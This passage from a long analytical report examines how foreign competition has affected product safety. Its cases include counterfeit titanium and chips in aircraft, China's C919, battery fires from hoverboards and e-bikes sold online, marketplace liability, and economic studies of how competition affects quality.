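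AOG was based in Surrey and made no parts, so it was not a cheaper foreign producer, but its case shows that the paper record offers little protection against a seller willing to forge it. Thieves can also exploit the system's last step, the destruction of worn-out parts. EASA's *Theft of Turbofan Engine Parts before Mutilation* describes how, in January 2026, somebody impersonated a scrap contractor in Spain and diverted 12 containers of engine parts that were no longer fit to fly. Three of the containers held critical parts or parts with a fixed service life.

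Bad aircraft parts have caused deaths before. In 1989 a Norwegian charter aircraft broke up over the sea, killing all 55 people on board. Investigators found substandard bolts in the tail.

### Titanium with false papers

A batch of titanium from China that reached both Boeing and Airbus is a more direct test of cheaper suppliers. Walker (2024), in *FAA investigating counterfeit titanium in Boeing and Airbus jets*, reported that Turkish Aerospace Industries bought the titanium from a little-known Chinese company in 2019 and sold it to several parts makers. Their parts went to Spirit AeroSystems, an American company that built fuselages for Boeing and wings for Airbus. People familiar with the case said an employee of the Chinese seller appeared to have forged certificates naming Baoji Titanium, a respected producer, as the source. Baoji said it had never dealt with the seller.

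In December 2023 one of the buyers, an Italian company, noticed that the titanium looked unusual and that the certificates seemed false. A parts supplier also found small holes caused by corrosion. Spirit told Boeing and Airbus the following month. By then the titanium had gone into parts of jets built between 2019 and 2023, including doors and an engine attachment on the Boeing 787 and heat shields on the 737 MAX and the Airbus A220. Nobody published how many aircraft contained it.

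Spirit quarantined the suspect parts and ran more than 1,000 tests, according to ABC News' *FAA investigating how titanium parts with falsified records wound up in Boeing*. The metal was the right grade but failed some tests, and Spirit could not confirm that the metal had gone through the approved manufacturing process. Boeing and Airbus said the aircraft were safe to fly. EASA had no evidence of a risk to the fleet, according to Bloomberg's *FAA Probes Suspect Titanium Supply Used in Airbus, Boeing Jets* (2024). The parts are not known to have caused any crash or injury, and no prosecution appears to have followed.

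These results are reassuring, but titanium parts may have to last for decades, and tests on fairly new parts could miss damage that takes years to develop, as with Takata's inflators. Without genuine records, engineers must either test for every possible fault or replace the part. Spirit expected airlines to replace most of the parts during routine maintenance, whatever the tests showed.

Regulators have since ordered checks for the wrong titanium in other parts. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; the Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) covers fittings that join the seat tracks on 37 American 787s. If the fittings failed in an emergency landing, they could injure seated passengers and obstruct the evacuation. Inspectors can identify the alloy with X-rays for about $1,360 an aircraft. Replacing all 20 possible fittings could cost up to $116,800. The FAA was still investigating how the wrong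 metal got into the fittings.

Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2026-27* (2026) concerns links that help hold the engines on the A220. It says suppliers' documents for the links' titanium were false and lists 64 aircraft whose links need to be checked or replaced. Airlines must replace the affected links before they reach 8,500 flights or 17,000 hours. Neither directive names the titanium's supplier, so this may not be the same metal that Spirit found.

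A separate Italian case is closer to the earlier example of the three-dollar part. Prosecutors in Brindisi allege that two subcontractors of the aerospace company Leonardo saved significant sums by using cheaper, unsuitable metals in parts for Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2024). AviTrader (2024) gives the prosecutors' count as at least 4,829 titanium and 1,158 aluminium components. The prosecutors said the parts were much weaker than they should have been, which affected aviation safety. They have asked a court to try seven people and the two companies, according to the Italian broadcaster Espansione TV. If the allegations are true, established local suppliers had the same incentive as an unknown foreign seller to save money on quality that buyers can't easily see.

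### Counterfeit chips in military aircraft

American military aircraft often stay in service long after manufacturers have stopped making the chips inside them. Repairers then have to buy old chips from independent dealers, and some of those chips are counterfeit. In 2011 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked several large contractors and testing companies what suspect parts they had found over two years. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012) records 1,800 cases involving about a million parts. The committee's staff traced about 100 of the cases, and more than 70% of those led to China. Most of the others led to places known for reselling Chinese parts.

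Many of the counterfeits were real chips from discarded electronics. Workers in China removed them by hand, sometimes washed them in river water, sanded off the old markings and printed new ones. The relabeled chips could pass for new ones or for a better model, such as one that tolerates more extreme temperatures. They may work when tested, so inspection on arrival is much less informative than it was for Hewlett-Packard's new Japanese chips. Xilinx, whose chips the counterfeiters had imitated, told the committee that it might be "next to impossible" to predict how much longer they would last.

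The committee described several ways in which these parts came to light:

| Aircraft | How the part came to light | Delay before the military was told |
|---|---|---|
| P-8A patrol aircraft | A chip fell out of its socket in an ice detector in December 2009 | About 20 months |
| C-27J transport | A memory chip failed in a cockpit display by November 2010 | About 10 months |
| SH-60B helicopter | The committee alerted the manufacturer, Raytheon, in 2011 | Not stated |

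The helicopter's suspect transistors had passed through five companies between the Chinese seller and Raytheon. One had sold them as scrap, but the next resold them as new because they seemed to be in their original packaging. In the C-27J case, the contractor had already installed the memory chip in more than 500 display units for several types of aircraft. The chip's Chinese supplier had sold the contractor's parent company over 28,000 parts, at least half of them suspect.

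The sample doesn't show what share of military parts was counterfeit, because the committee asked only for suspect ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) got more direct evidence about online sellers by buying parts undercover. *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports that none of the 16 parts GAO bought was genuine, and that some sellers supplied parts under part numbers the investigators had made up. GAO generally chose among the cheapest offers, so its result shows the danger of buying on price from unknown dealers but doesn't measure the quality of Chinese electronics as a whole.

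The Senate investigation did not report any deaths from counterfeit parts. In 2020 an F-16 pilot died in an accident in which his ejection seat failed. His widow sued the seat's makers in 2022, alleging that its electronics may have included counterfeit parts.

Contractors had little financial reason to look hard for fakes while the government paid for repairs. Replacing suspect memory chips in the computers of one missile system cost taxpayers nearly $2.7 million. In the defence act for 2012, Congress made contractors responsible for detecting counterfeits and paying to replace them, according to Stars and Stripes' *Flood of Chinese counterfeit parts put US aircraft at risk, report says* (2012). American courts could not reach the Chinese workshops, but prosecutors did pursue some American dealers. In 2015 a Massachusetts dealer received a 37-month sentence for importing counterfeit chips,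 some meant for Navy submarines.

### China's C919

The Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), a state-owned company, built the C919 to compete with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. China certified it in September 2022, and it entered airline service there in May 2023. A Chinese airline gave the C919's list price that year as $99 million. The A320neo's was $110.6 million in 2018, the last year Airbus published list prices. Airlines usually get large discounts, so these prices do not show how much cheaper the C919 is in practice.

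COMAC also wants European certification. EASA has sent its own pilots to fly the C919, and by July 2026 they were finishing their tests. *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) cites unnamed sources for that finding, and EASA has not announced a certification date. Its director said in April 2025 that approval would take three to six years, which implies 2028 at the earliest. In November 2026, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described certification as a multi-year process.

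Flight tests cannot show how well the C919 will age. Its first deep maintenance inspections began in 2026 and should provide evidence about its long-term durability, according to *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch* (Chen, 2026).

Meanwhile, COMAC can sell wherever other regulators accept China's certificate. Chinese airlines have begun flying the C919 to nearby countries, including Mongolia, but by November 2026 foreign airlines operated only nine COMAC jets, all smaller C909s in Southeast Asia. An executive at the parent company of Malaysia Airlines said Western certification would give the C919 more opportunities (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*). European approval is therefore valuable to COMAC even for sales outside Europe, much as the WHO's approval was to Indian drugmakers.

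That value also puts pressure on the regulator. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports a claim that Airbus deliveries in China were late because EASA was taking so long to approve the C919. If China is holding up those deliveries, Airbus has a commercial reason to want its competitor approved sooner, and EASA has to assess the C919 while the delay hurts a European company.

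## Battery devices and other electronics sold online from China

An aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before its first sale, but most consumer goods need no permit or inspection before they enter the United States. A small factory in Shenzhen, in southern China, can therefore sell a battery online to an American family without anyone in the United States having looked at it.

### Selling without an importer

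Chinese goods used to reach Americans mainly through an importer and a shop. Both had reason to check the goods, because an injured customer could sue either one and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household goods, could inspect their premises. Many importers hired inspectors in China. One inspection company found in 2018 that 26% of the Chinese products it checked did not meet the buyer's specifications, according to *Unsafe and Unregulated Chinese Consumer Goods*, a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on trade with China. An importer could send those goods back, but a family that orders directly from the factory has no inspector to identify them.

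By December 2023, almost 49% of the top independent sellers on Amazon were in China, up from 18% in January 2017. Many sellers also posted goods straight to customers, and until May 2025, Chinese parcels worth less than $800 entered the United States duty-free and with little paperwork. The USCC report's figures imply that in 2023 the CPSC inspected about one in 56,000 of the small parcels from all countries, compared with one in 2,200 of the items that came through normal customs.

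The CPSC needs a seller's agreement or a legal order to recall a dangerous product, and a foreign seller can ignore the agency. If the seller doesn't answer, the CPSC can warn the public by itself. It issued three such warnings in 2020 and 38 in 2023, at least 20 of them about Chinese goods. In one case, the seller Poetint002 refused to recall or refund baby loungers that could suffocate an infant.

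Anonymous selling also weakens the effect of reputation in Shapiro's model, where a seller who cheats loses future sales. Suppose unsafe cells save a battery seller $20,000 a month, and a marketplace closes its account after three months. If it costs $10,000 to open a new account and win back a good place in the search results, the seller is $50,000 ahead. The marketplace would have to close the account within two weeks to remove the profit.

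The same product can also return through other sellers. Congress banned flat covers for swimming pool drains in 2007 because suction had trapped and killed children. Between September 2022 and 2024, the CPSC announced seven recalls of nearly identical flat covers, all made in China and sold on Amazon by Chinese companies. The commission's staff then found another that looked the same and reported it to Amazon three times before the listing disappeared.

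### What the recall figures show

In 2014, Chinese products made up 23% of the consumer goods under the CPSC's authority but 51% of its recalls. Relative to their market share, they were recalled about three and a half times as often as other goods.

Some of this difference may come from the kinds of products China makes, so a Chinese toaster was not necessarily three and a half times as dangerous as an American one. China makes a large share of the world's toys and small electrical goods, which regulators recall more often than towels or saucepans. Suppose regulators recall four in every thousand toys and electrical products, and one in every thousand of everything else, wherever they are made. If toys and electrical goods are 80% of Chinese products and 20% of products from elsewhere, the recall rate will be 3.4 per thousand for Chinese products and 1.6 for the rest. The Chinese rate is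 more than twice as high, even though no Chinese product is worse than its equivalent from another country.

A recall also does not show who caused the fault. In August 2007 the American toymaker Mattel recalled about 18 million toys with small magnets that could come loose and injure a child who swallowed them. Mattel later told the Chinese government that Mattel's own design was to blame. It also recalled toys that had been given lead paint during manufacturing in China, but those recalls were much smaller.

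Recalls also depend on somebody finding the fault and companies cooperating. *Trade Flow of U.S. Recalled Consumer Products* (Lindgren, 2014) found that, in American recalls from 2006 and 2007, exporting countries with better institutions had relatively more goods recalled. This may be because their companies kept better records and answered the regulator's letters, rather than because their products were more dangerous. If so, the worst online sellers may hardly appear in the recall figures.

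China's share of recalls has barely changed since 2014. In 2023 it was 168 of 323, or 52%, when China supplied just over 25% of American consumer product imports. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the 2023 import share excludes American-made goods and undercounts online orders. The commission's data also stop before the United States ended the parcel exemption for China, so they cannot show whether that change made imports safer.

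Official notices that a product has broken a safety rule do not need the seller's consent. China's share of these was higher, at 1,724 of 2,347 in 2023 (73%). But the CPSC aims its inspections at importers that have broken the rules before or are new to regulated products, so this figure partly reflects which importers it inspects.

### The toy recalls and the 2008 law

The CPSC announced 448 recalls in 2007, up from 320 the year before, and just over half were for children's products. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which set strict limits on lead, raised penalties and created a public database of reported injuries. It also required makers of children's products to have them tested by an outside laboratory that the CPSC accepts.

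Annual recalls fell to 219 by 2021, which is consistent with safer products, but rose by almost half over the next two years. Congress also wrote the law narrowly, with toys in mind. Makers of most other goods that need a safety test can still do the test themselves or choose a laboratory without CPSC approval, so the law did little for the safety of battery devices for adults.

### Hoverboards

A hoverboard is a two-wheeled electric board that balances itself. In 2015 many small Chinese factories copied the same basic design, and sellers offered the boards online under many different names. That winter some began to catch fire.

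In a lithium-ion cell, a thin film separates the two electrodes. If a metal particle or a badly folded layer pierces the film, current flows through the hole and heats the cell until its flammable liquid ignites. The heat then sets off the neighbouring cells, a process called thermal runaway. A good battery pack uses clean, well-made cells and a circuit that stops charging when the cells are full. Some makers saved money on both. British inspectors had examined about 17,000 imported hoverboards by early December 2015 and judged 88% of them unsafe because of faults in parts such as the plug, charger, battery or cut-off switch.

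Standards existed for battery cells and chargers, but not for a complete hoverboard, whose safety depends on how the parts work together. UL, an American testing company, wrote one within months, called UL 2272. It covers the battery, charger and motor circuits as a system, and its tests include overcharging, dropping and short-circuiting the board. UL began offering certification in February 2016.

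The standard was voluntary, but on 18 February the CPSC told manufacturers, importers and shops that it would treat boards that did not meet the standard as defective, and might seize or recall them. By then the agency had received reports of 52 fires in 24 states since the start of December. Customs officers in Chicago had already seized more than 16,000 boards for carrying counterfeit trademarks. In July 2016 ten companies recalled 501,000 boards after 99 reports of batteries overheating or catching fire. That is about one report for every 5,000 boards, so nearly all owners had had no trouble with theirs.

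Hoverboard fires became less frequent but did not stop. The 52 reports came in over 11 weeks, or about 20 a month. By late 2017 the CPSC had counted more than 250 incidents in total, which implies roughly nine a month after its February 2016 letter. That total includes overheating as well as fires. Sales had also fallen, so the new standard probably explains only part of the decline. In March 2017 a fire that started with a charging hoverboard killed two girls in Pennsylvania, and another killed two sisters there in 2022. The hoverboard in the 2022 fire was from an American brand, Jetson, and Target had sold the model in its shops.

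The hoverboard's defects came to light much faster than those in Takata's inflators because the boards burned within weeks of purchase, often on camera, and the cause was obvious. Airlines banned them and Amazon withdrew many of them in December 2015, before any regulator had a standard to enforce. Chinese ownership did not prevent a company from meeting the later standard, since the first certified board came from Segway, which the Chinese company Ninebot had bought a year earlier.

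### Electric bicycle batteries in New York

New York State legalised electric bicycles in 2020, and the pandemic sent thousands of delivery workers out on them. Many bought cheap replacement batteries and often charged them in their flats, where a fire can block the only way out.

The table counts fires from the lithium-ion batteries in such devices. The fire figures come from the fire department (FDNY), mostly through articles on the local news site THE CITY from 2022, 2023 and early 2024. The deaths for 2023 and 2024 come from FDNY (2025). The figures for 2025 come from *Battery found at deadly Sunset Park fire days after similar blaze* (Khalifeh, 2026), and those for 2026 come from *City Must Bring Back Successful Lithium-Ion Battery-Swap* (Lebowitz, 2026).

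| Year | Fires | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | 0 |
| 2020 | 44 | 0 |
| 2021 | 104 | 4 |
| 2022 | 220 | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 18 |
| 2024 | 277 | 6 |
| 2025 | 292 | 1 |
| 2026 (to 20 November) | 421 | 9 |

The total for 2026 apparently leaves out a fire in Sunset Park, Brooklyn, that killed six people on 5 November. Firefighters found a lithium-ion battery there but had not confirmed that it started the fire. If the battery did start it, the year's total would be 15 deaths.

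Many of the victims had no part in buying the battery. In June 2023 a fire in a Chinatown repair shop killed four people in the flats above it.

In March 2023 the city made certification compulsory. Since that September, shops have been allowed to sell or rent electric bicycles, scooters and their batteries only if these products meet the relevant UL standard. The standard for scooters is UL 2272, which UL wrote for hoverboards.

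Deaths then fell from 18 to one in two years, and the fire department took this as a sign that enforcement and public education were working. But the number of fires inside buildings fell only slightly. *'Everyone Should Be Furious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that 33% of the fires in 2023 were outside buildings, which leaves about 180 inside. In 2025 there were still 167 inside. If indoor fires had been as deadly as in 2023, about 17 people would have died in 2025. People may have learned to keep batteries away from doors, but luck could account for much of the difference, because the numbers are small and a single fire can kill several people. One in the Bronx killed four in October 2026.

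Most of the increase in 2026 came from outdoor fires. The department had counted 137 of them by July, up from 48 a year earlier (Mixson, 2026, *FDNY reports NYC's first Li-ion battery fire death of 2026*). Many started in garbage trucks, because people throw worn-out batteries away with their household waste. A delivery worker may charge a battery several times a day, which wears it out quickly, and many batteries now seem to be wearing out at the same time.

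Certifying new batteries does little about old ones. The department's deputy commissioner told the City Council that even a certified battery can become dangerous after years of knocks, road salt and extreme heat and cold. The yearly totals also don't separate certified batteries from uncertified ones or account for how many batteries were in use. If the number in use has grown a lot since 2023, a steady number of indoor fires would mean that batteries had become safer on average.

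### Whether the city enforces its law

The fire department inspected bicycle shops 843 times in 2025 but only about half as often in 2026 up to late November, and said it now rarely sees uncertified batteries for sale. But the city's consumer protection agency visited just over 200 shops in August and September 2026 and recorded 136 violations, including sales of uncertified batteries, according to FireRescue1's *NYC e-bike shop sweep finds 136 violations amid deadly battery fires* (2026). Both accounts may be right, since some of the violations were for missing safety notices.

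Penalties have not always changed a shop's behaviour. One Manhattan shop burned in December 2024 after inspectors had visited several times and issued "violations and summonses each time" (FDNY, 2024). The city can close a shop after three violations in three years. A bill proposed in November 2026 would lower that to two in two years (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Bill would make it easier for officials to close NYC shops*, 2026).

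But inspectors cannot visit a seller in Shenzhen, and New Yorkers can still buy uncertified batteries online. A shop could also make untested products look certified with counterfeit UL stickers, which a local television station found for sale on a Chinese website in 2023.

Delivery workers who already own an unsafe battery need a reason to give it up. A $2 million city programme exchanged unsafe bicycles and batteries for certified ones, but it expired after reaching only about 400 workers, at roughly $5,000 each. The council has also considered making it illegal to own an uncertified battery, but critics object that this would punish poor workers who may not know what they bought.

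On 3 December 2026 the New York City Council passed six electric bicycle bills, and it plans to consider more in early 2027, according to CBS News' *NYC Council passes 6 e-bike safety bills*. The most disputed bill phases out bicycles that can go faster than 25 miles an hour, with almost three years before penalties begin (Gonella, 2026, *NYC Council poised to pass sweeping e-bike safety measures including speed limits*).

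### Making marketplaces responsible

If nobody can reach the seller, the obvious alternative is to hold the website that took the order responsible. It has money, an address and the customer's contact details. The cheap part in the earlier example saves $3 and causes $100 of expected harm. A marketplace that earned $15 on each unit would lose money if it had to pay for even a fifth of that harm, so it would want proof of safety before listing the product.

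In July 2024 the CPSC unanimously decided that Amazon was a "distributor" of products sold through its Fulfilled by Amazon programme, with a legal duty to carry out recalls, because it stores the goods, takes payment, posts them and handles returns. The case concerned more than 400,000 products, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound and hair dryers without protection against electrocution. Amazon argues that it is only an intermediary for other companies' sales, much like a delivery service. Marketplaces can also fairly say that they cannot take apart every product, and that honest small sellers would bear part of the cost of checking.

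A second order followed in January 2025, and Amazon sued the agency that March, according to Foley's *The CPSC and Amazon*. Consumer Reports' *Amazon refuses to take legal responsibility for consumer safety* denounced the suit. Even if the orders stand, they cover only goods that pass through Amazon's warehouses. They would not cover a seller who mails parcels from China, which is one reason the USCC wanted Congress to classify Chinese shopping platforms as distributors too.

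American courts have disagreed about whether injured customers can make Amazon pay, so a customer's chance of compensation depends partly on the state. In California, appeal courts held that Amazon could be liable for an exploding laptop battery (2020) and a burning hoverboard (2021), even though other companies had sold them. The Texas Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Amazon was not the seller of a remote control whose battery had injured a toddler. In a Tennessee case, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that Amazon had not sold the hoverboard that burned down a family's house, but it allowed the family to argue that Amazon, which knew of other fires, had not warned them adequately.

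The European Union has gone further with its general product safety regulation, in force since December 2024, which requires that a company in the Union take responsibility for each product sold there. Marketplaces must collect sellers' identities and remove a dangerous listing within two working days of an official order. In July 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that the Chinese platform Temu was doing too little to keep illegal products off its site. The Commission's test purchases had included baby toys and small electronics that broke the rules.

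A new European directive on compensation covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. If neither exists, the company that stored and posted the product becomes liable. A marketplace can also be liable if it led an ordinary buyer to think it was the supplier and fails to name a responsible company within a month. This restores much of the protection customers lost when the importer disappeared. But a European representative with an address and no money could satisfy the rules and still be unable to compensate someone whose house burned down.

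## The conditions that decided the direction

Japanese competition led American chip makers to improve their products, but price pressure also led carmakers to buy dangerous airbag inflators from a Japanese firm. Price pressure alone therefore does not determine whether safety rises or falls.

Six other conditions varied between the cases. The first three were whether buyers or testers could see a difference in quality before anyone was hurt, whether a gatekeeper could exclude a bad product, and whether failures came soon after the sale and were easy to trace. The other three were whether the maker lost money over failures, through lawsuits, repairs or lost sales; whether the entrant wanted a lasting reputation; and whether the incumbents had the money and knowledge to improve.

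| Case | Direction | Visible before harm | Gatekeeper could exclude | Quick, traceable failure | Maker lost money | Entrant wanted a reputation | Incumbents could improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips and televisions | Reliability rose | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese cars in America | Reliability rose, little effect on crash safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
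| Chinese cars in Europe | Entrants became safer, effect on incumbents unknown | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Takata's inflators | Safety fell | No | No | No | Late | Yes | Yes |
| Generics in America | Safety probably fell for older drugs | No | Partly | No | Rarely | Rarely | Unclear |
| HIV medicines | Quality stayed high | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Already good |
| Aircraft and parts | Mixed | Partly | Aircraft yes, parts partly | Rarely | Partly | Aircraft makers only | Yes |
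| Battery devices | Safety fell, then partly recovered | Not at first | Not at first | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Unclear |

These entries are judgements, and some leave out differences within a case. For example, the entries for Japanese cars describe reliability, because buyers could not compare crash protection until regulators published test results.

Buyers or testers could see the difference in all four cases where reliability or safety rose or stayed high, but not, at least at first, in the three where safety fell. The cases split almost the same way by whether the maker lost money, so the table cannot separate the effects of the two conditions. They tend to occur together because a firm rarely loses sales over a fault that nobody has found.

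The other conditions match the outcomes less well. Nobody had the power to exclude unreliable cars from the American market, but cars became more reliable anyway. A weak HIV pill does its harm slowly and is hard to identify, yet the pills stayed good. Hoverboards with bad batteries caught fire within weeks of purchase, but factories still shipped them. Takata had longstanding customers and a reputation to lose, but it still sold defective airbags.

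Six conditions that each hold or fail can combine in 64 ways, so eight cases cannot show what each condition contributes. Comparing pairs of cases that are alike in most respects is more informative.

### Pairs of similar cases

Indian companies, including Ranbaxy, made both ordinary generics for American pharmacies and HIV medicines for poor countries. The main difference was that aid agencies bought in bulk and relied on the WHO's list, while American pharmacies usually chose by price.

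These two cases suggest that a gatekeeper can protect hidden quality even when margins are thin, as long as it can turn to other suppliers. The FDA had too few alternative suppliers of the cancer drug cisplatin. The comparison is imperfect because aid agencies also had donors' money to spend on checks.

Whole cars and airbag inflators are another useful comparison. Japanese companies sold both in America during the same years, had reputations to protect, and faced the same courts. Rivals could match or beat their quality. But surveys found rattles and faulty doors within months, while the inflators took years to become dangerous and the danger showed only in a crash. Competition improved what owners could report on, but not the inflators' propellant.

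The delay would have mattered less if somebody had tested moistened propellant early on, because a good test can reveal a defect before the product fails. HIV medicines also fail slowly, but laboratories can measure their ingredients and how they dissolve.

There was no good test for hoverboards, but they failed quickly, and the fires led to a safety standard within months, whereas Takata's airbags failed slowly and went without a lasting investigation for years. Even so, the hoverboard fires did little to discipline anonymous sellers, who could open a new account.

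The Hyderabad pharmacies come closest to an experiment, because the MedPlus chain opened largely where it could find premises. No gatekeeper intervened, and most customers could not judge the medicine. Competition still protected quality, because it gave pharmacists, who could judge their wholesalers, a reason to choose them carefully.

### What seems necessary, and what only helps

Competition seems to protect hidden quality only if somebody can judge the product before it does harm and the maker loses money when the judgement is unfavourable. It matters less how the maker loses the money. Hewlett-Packard could order fewer chips from a careless supplier, the WHO could remove a medicine from its list, and Euro NCAP could withhold a star.

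Buyers may choose a less safe product even when its safety rating is public. Chery, for example, sold cars with two- and three-star ratings in Australia to people who mainly wanted a low price. Buyers also have little reason to care about harm to others, such as neighbours in the flat above a charging battery. In both situations, protection depends on a gatekeeper that can exclude the product. Where buyers can judge quality and bear the harm themselves, as with a car that keeps breaking down, a gatekeeper is useful but not essential.

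Quick failure and a lasting reputation help, but they aren't enough to make products safer, because an entrant that wants a good name will work on the qualities its customers notice, which may not include safety. The incumbents' ability to improve mainly determines who makes the better products. If they can't improve, they lose sales or leave the market, and average safety then depends on the entrant.

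Boeing's 737 MAX fits this account badly. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, and Boeing had a reputation to protect, ample engineering skill and a great deal to lose. Competition from Airbus still contributed to a design that killed 346 people. The FAA depended on Boeing's employees for much of what it knew, so the account could be refined to say that the gatekeeper must be able to assess the product independently of its maker. That refinement is sensible, but it is less convincing because it was made after the crashes.

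Detroit in the late 1970s is also hard to fit into this account. Nearly every condition for better reliability was present, but GM and Ford fell further behind the Japanese between the 1977 and 1980 model years, when they were redesigning much of their range. The conditions may predict an industry's direction over a decade but be of little use over the next three years.

### Firms near the quality frontier and firms far behind

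Large samples can test whether the cases are typical. *Import Competition and Quality Upgrading* (Amiti and Khandelwal, 2013) tested whether a country's products improved faster when its own low tariffs exposed its firms to more import competition at home. It used data on about 10,000 products that 56 countries exported to the United States between 1990 and 2005.

The effect of cheaper foreign competition depended on how close a product was to the quality frontier. Economists expect this because competition changes how much a firm gains by improving its product. Suppose an upgrade costs $5 million. The table shows two firms' profits, excluding that cost.

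| Firm and tariff | Profit without upgrade | Profit with upgrade | Gain from upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the frontier, high tariff | $10 million | $13 million | $3 million |
| Near the frontier, low tariff | $2 million | $11 million | $9 million |
| Far behind, high tariff | $4 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| Far behind, low tariff | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Behind a high tariff, the leading firm earns well without improving, so the upgrade is not worth $5 million. When the tariff falls, the firm would lose much of its profit if it didn't improve, so it upgrades to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Economists call this the escape-competition effect. The lagging firm does the reverse, which is called the discouragement effect. It would upgrade if the tariff protected its profits, but once better foreign goods arrive, even an improved product earns almost nothing.

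Amiti and Khandelwal found that in countries where it was relatively easy to do business, a tariff cut of 10 percentage points went with about 3.8 points more quality growth over five years for products near the frontier, and about 5.2 points less for those far behind. In countries with more obstacles to business, the effects were small or unclear, probably because a lower tariff does little to increase competition if firms cannot easily enter or leave a market.

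The end of rich countries' textile quotas in 2005 provided another test. Chinese exports surged in the products the quotas had restricted most. Leading countries' goods improved faster relative to lagging countries' goods in those products than in other textiles.

The best American chip makers of 1980 fit this pattern because they were already close to the Japanese in quality. American carmakers fit it less well, since they improved a great deal despite being about ten years behind in reliability. They were much larger than most lagging firms and could learn directly from Japanese factories in America.

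The study's measure of quality leaves out most aspects of safety. It rates a product higher if it sells more at a given price. In 2005, for example, Indian women's trousers cost $140 on average and Venezuelan ones $163, but India sold over a million more, so the method rated the Indian trousers higher. It also put China at the quality frontier in 44% of the products it exported to America, although the main results held when the researchers excluded China.

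Buyers do not pay for what they cannot see, and a car with a deteriorating inflator would score as well as one with a sound inflator. The same problem limits the escape-competition effect. Autoliv made safer inflators than Takata, but could not escape its cheaper rival that way, because carmakers did not reward the added safety.

### Electronics firms with close Chinese rivals

*Escaping Product Market Rivalry Through Innovation* (Xia, Cassiman and Wehrheim, 2025) studied individual firms instead of whole countries. It compared the product descriptions in 668 American electronics companies' annual reports with customs descriptions of goods from Chinese firms that first exported to America between 2001 and 2003. It treated more similar descriptions as a sign of more direct competition.

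A company at the 75th percentile of similarity produced about 10% more patents after the Chinese firms arrived, relative to one at the 25th percentile. Xia and colleagues also confirmed an earlier finding that patenting fell in the industries most exposed to Chinese imports. Both results can hold because the first only compares companies within the same industry. Firms with close Chinese rivals did better than the others, but this doesn't show that Chinese competition increased innovation overall.

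Much of the extra activity was in technologies new to the company, and some firms entered new lines of business. A firm can respond to a cheaper rival by dropping the contested product instead of improving it, as Intel did when it gave up dynamic RAM for microprocessors. That may be good for the firm, but it leaves the safety of the original product to the firms that still make it. Patents also do not show whether a product has become safer.

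### How much a country's reputation matters

An entrant's concern for its reputation protects buyers only if buyers respond to bad news. Zhong (2022), in *Reputation of Quality in International Trade*, tested whether they do by matching American recalls with imports from 1990 to 2009. In Zhong's model, consumers start with an opinion of each exporting country and revise it as they see how many of its products regulators recall.

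Zhong studied six types of product with frequent recalls: toys, batteries, lamps, hair dryers and two kinds of sweater. The evidence that a worse reputation reduced a country's sales was clear only for toys. A 10% better reputation gave a toy exporter about 24% more market share. Parents may pay closer attention to recalls than lamp buyers do. The results for the other products were too uncertain to rule out an effect, and the sweater figures mixed adults' clothes with the children's clothes that regulators usually recalled.

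Even for toys, an average large exporting country would need 57.5 years without a recall to improve its reputation by 10%. A factory owner has little reason to spend money on safety for a benefit that arrives decades later and that every other factory in the country shares.

The 57.5 years should not be taken literally, because the model assumes that consumers never forget, so a recall from 1990 counts as much as one from last month. Japan's experience suggests that reputations can change faster. Foreigners thought Japanese exports were shoddy after the Second World War, but by 1980 many Americans preferred Japanese cars. Japanese firms sold under their own brands, and magazines compared those brands, so a careful company could earn a good reputation before the country as a whole had one.

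Zhong also simulated a weaker safety agency that caught 60% of unsafe toys instead of 90%. Consumers trusted every exporting country less, and small exporters took longest to regain trust because consumers saw few of their toys. A strict agency can therefore help careful newcomers as well as consumers. In the simulation, the weaker agency cost American consumers nearly $6 billion a quarter, in early 1980s dollars, but that figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

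### Whether strict markets raise standards elsewhere

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade can spread strict standards instead of undermining them. When a large, rich market adopts a strict rule, foreign firms comply so they can keep selling there. Because they have already paid to improve their products, they have less reason to oppose the same rule at home. They may even support it, since it would burden domestic rivals that have not done so. Vogel called this the California effect, after the state whose environmental rules other states had copied.

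Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, developed a later version for the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argued that a market can set standards for the world if it is large and its regulators are both able and willing to impose strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Firms must also find it cheaper to make one version of a product for every market than several. Under these conditions, a firm may follow European rules everywhere, even if no other government adopts them.

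Suppose a company sells 100,000 cars a year in a strict market and 400,000 elsewhere, and making two versions costs an extra €10 million a year. If the strict market requires a part that adds €20 per car, fitting it to the other 400,000 costs €8 million, so the company makes one safer version for everyone. If the part adds €40, fitting it to those cars costs €16 million, so the company makes a cheaper version for the other markets.

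Evidence from Chinese exporters supports part of this argument. *Impact of border rejection experience on export performance* (Inui, Obashi and Yang, 2024) studies Chinese firms whose shipments the FDA refused at the American border between 2002 and 2007. The FDA checks imports such as food, medicines and cosmetics. Refused firms became more likely to leave the American market, but those that kept exporting there sold more, charged higher prices and appeared to improve their quality. Their exports worldwide improved too, which fits Bradford's idea of a single version.

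Firms that left the American market, by contrast, were more likely to begin selling in other foreign countries, and their prices there did not suggest that their products had improved. Strict border checks can therefore raise the standards of some exporters while diverting other exporters' unimproved goods to countries with weaker checks, where safety may fall.

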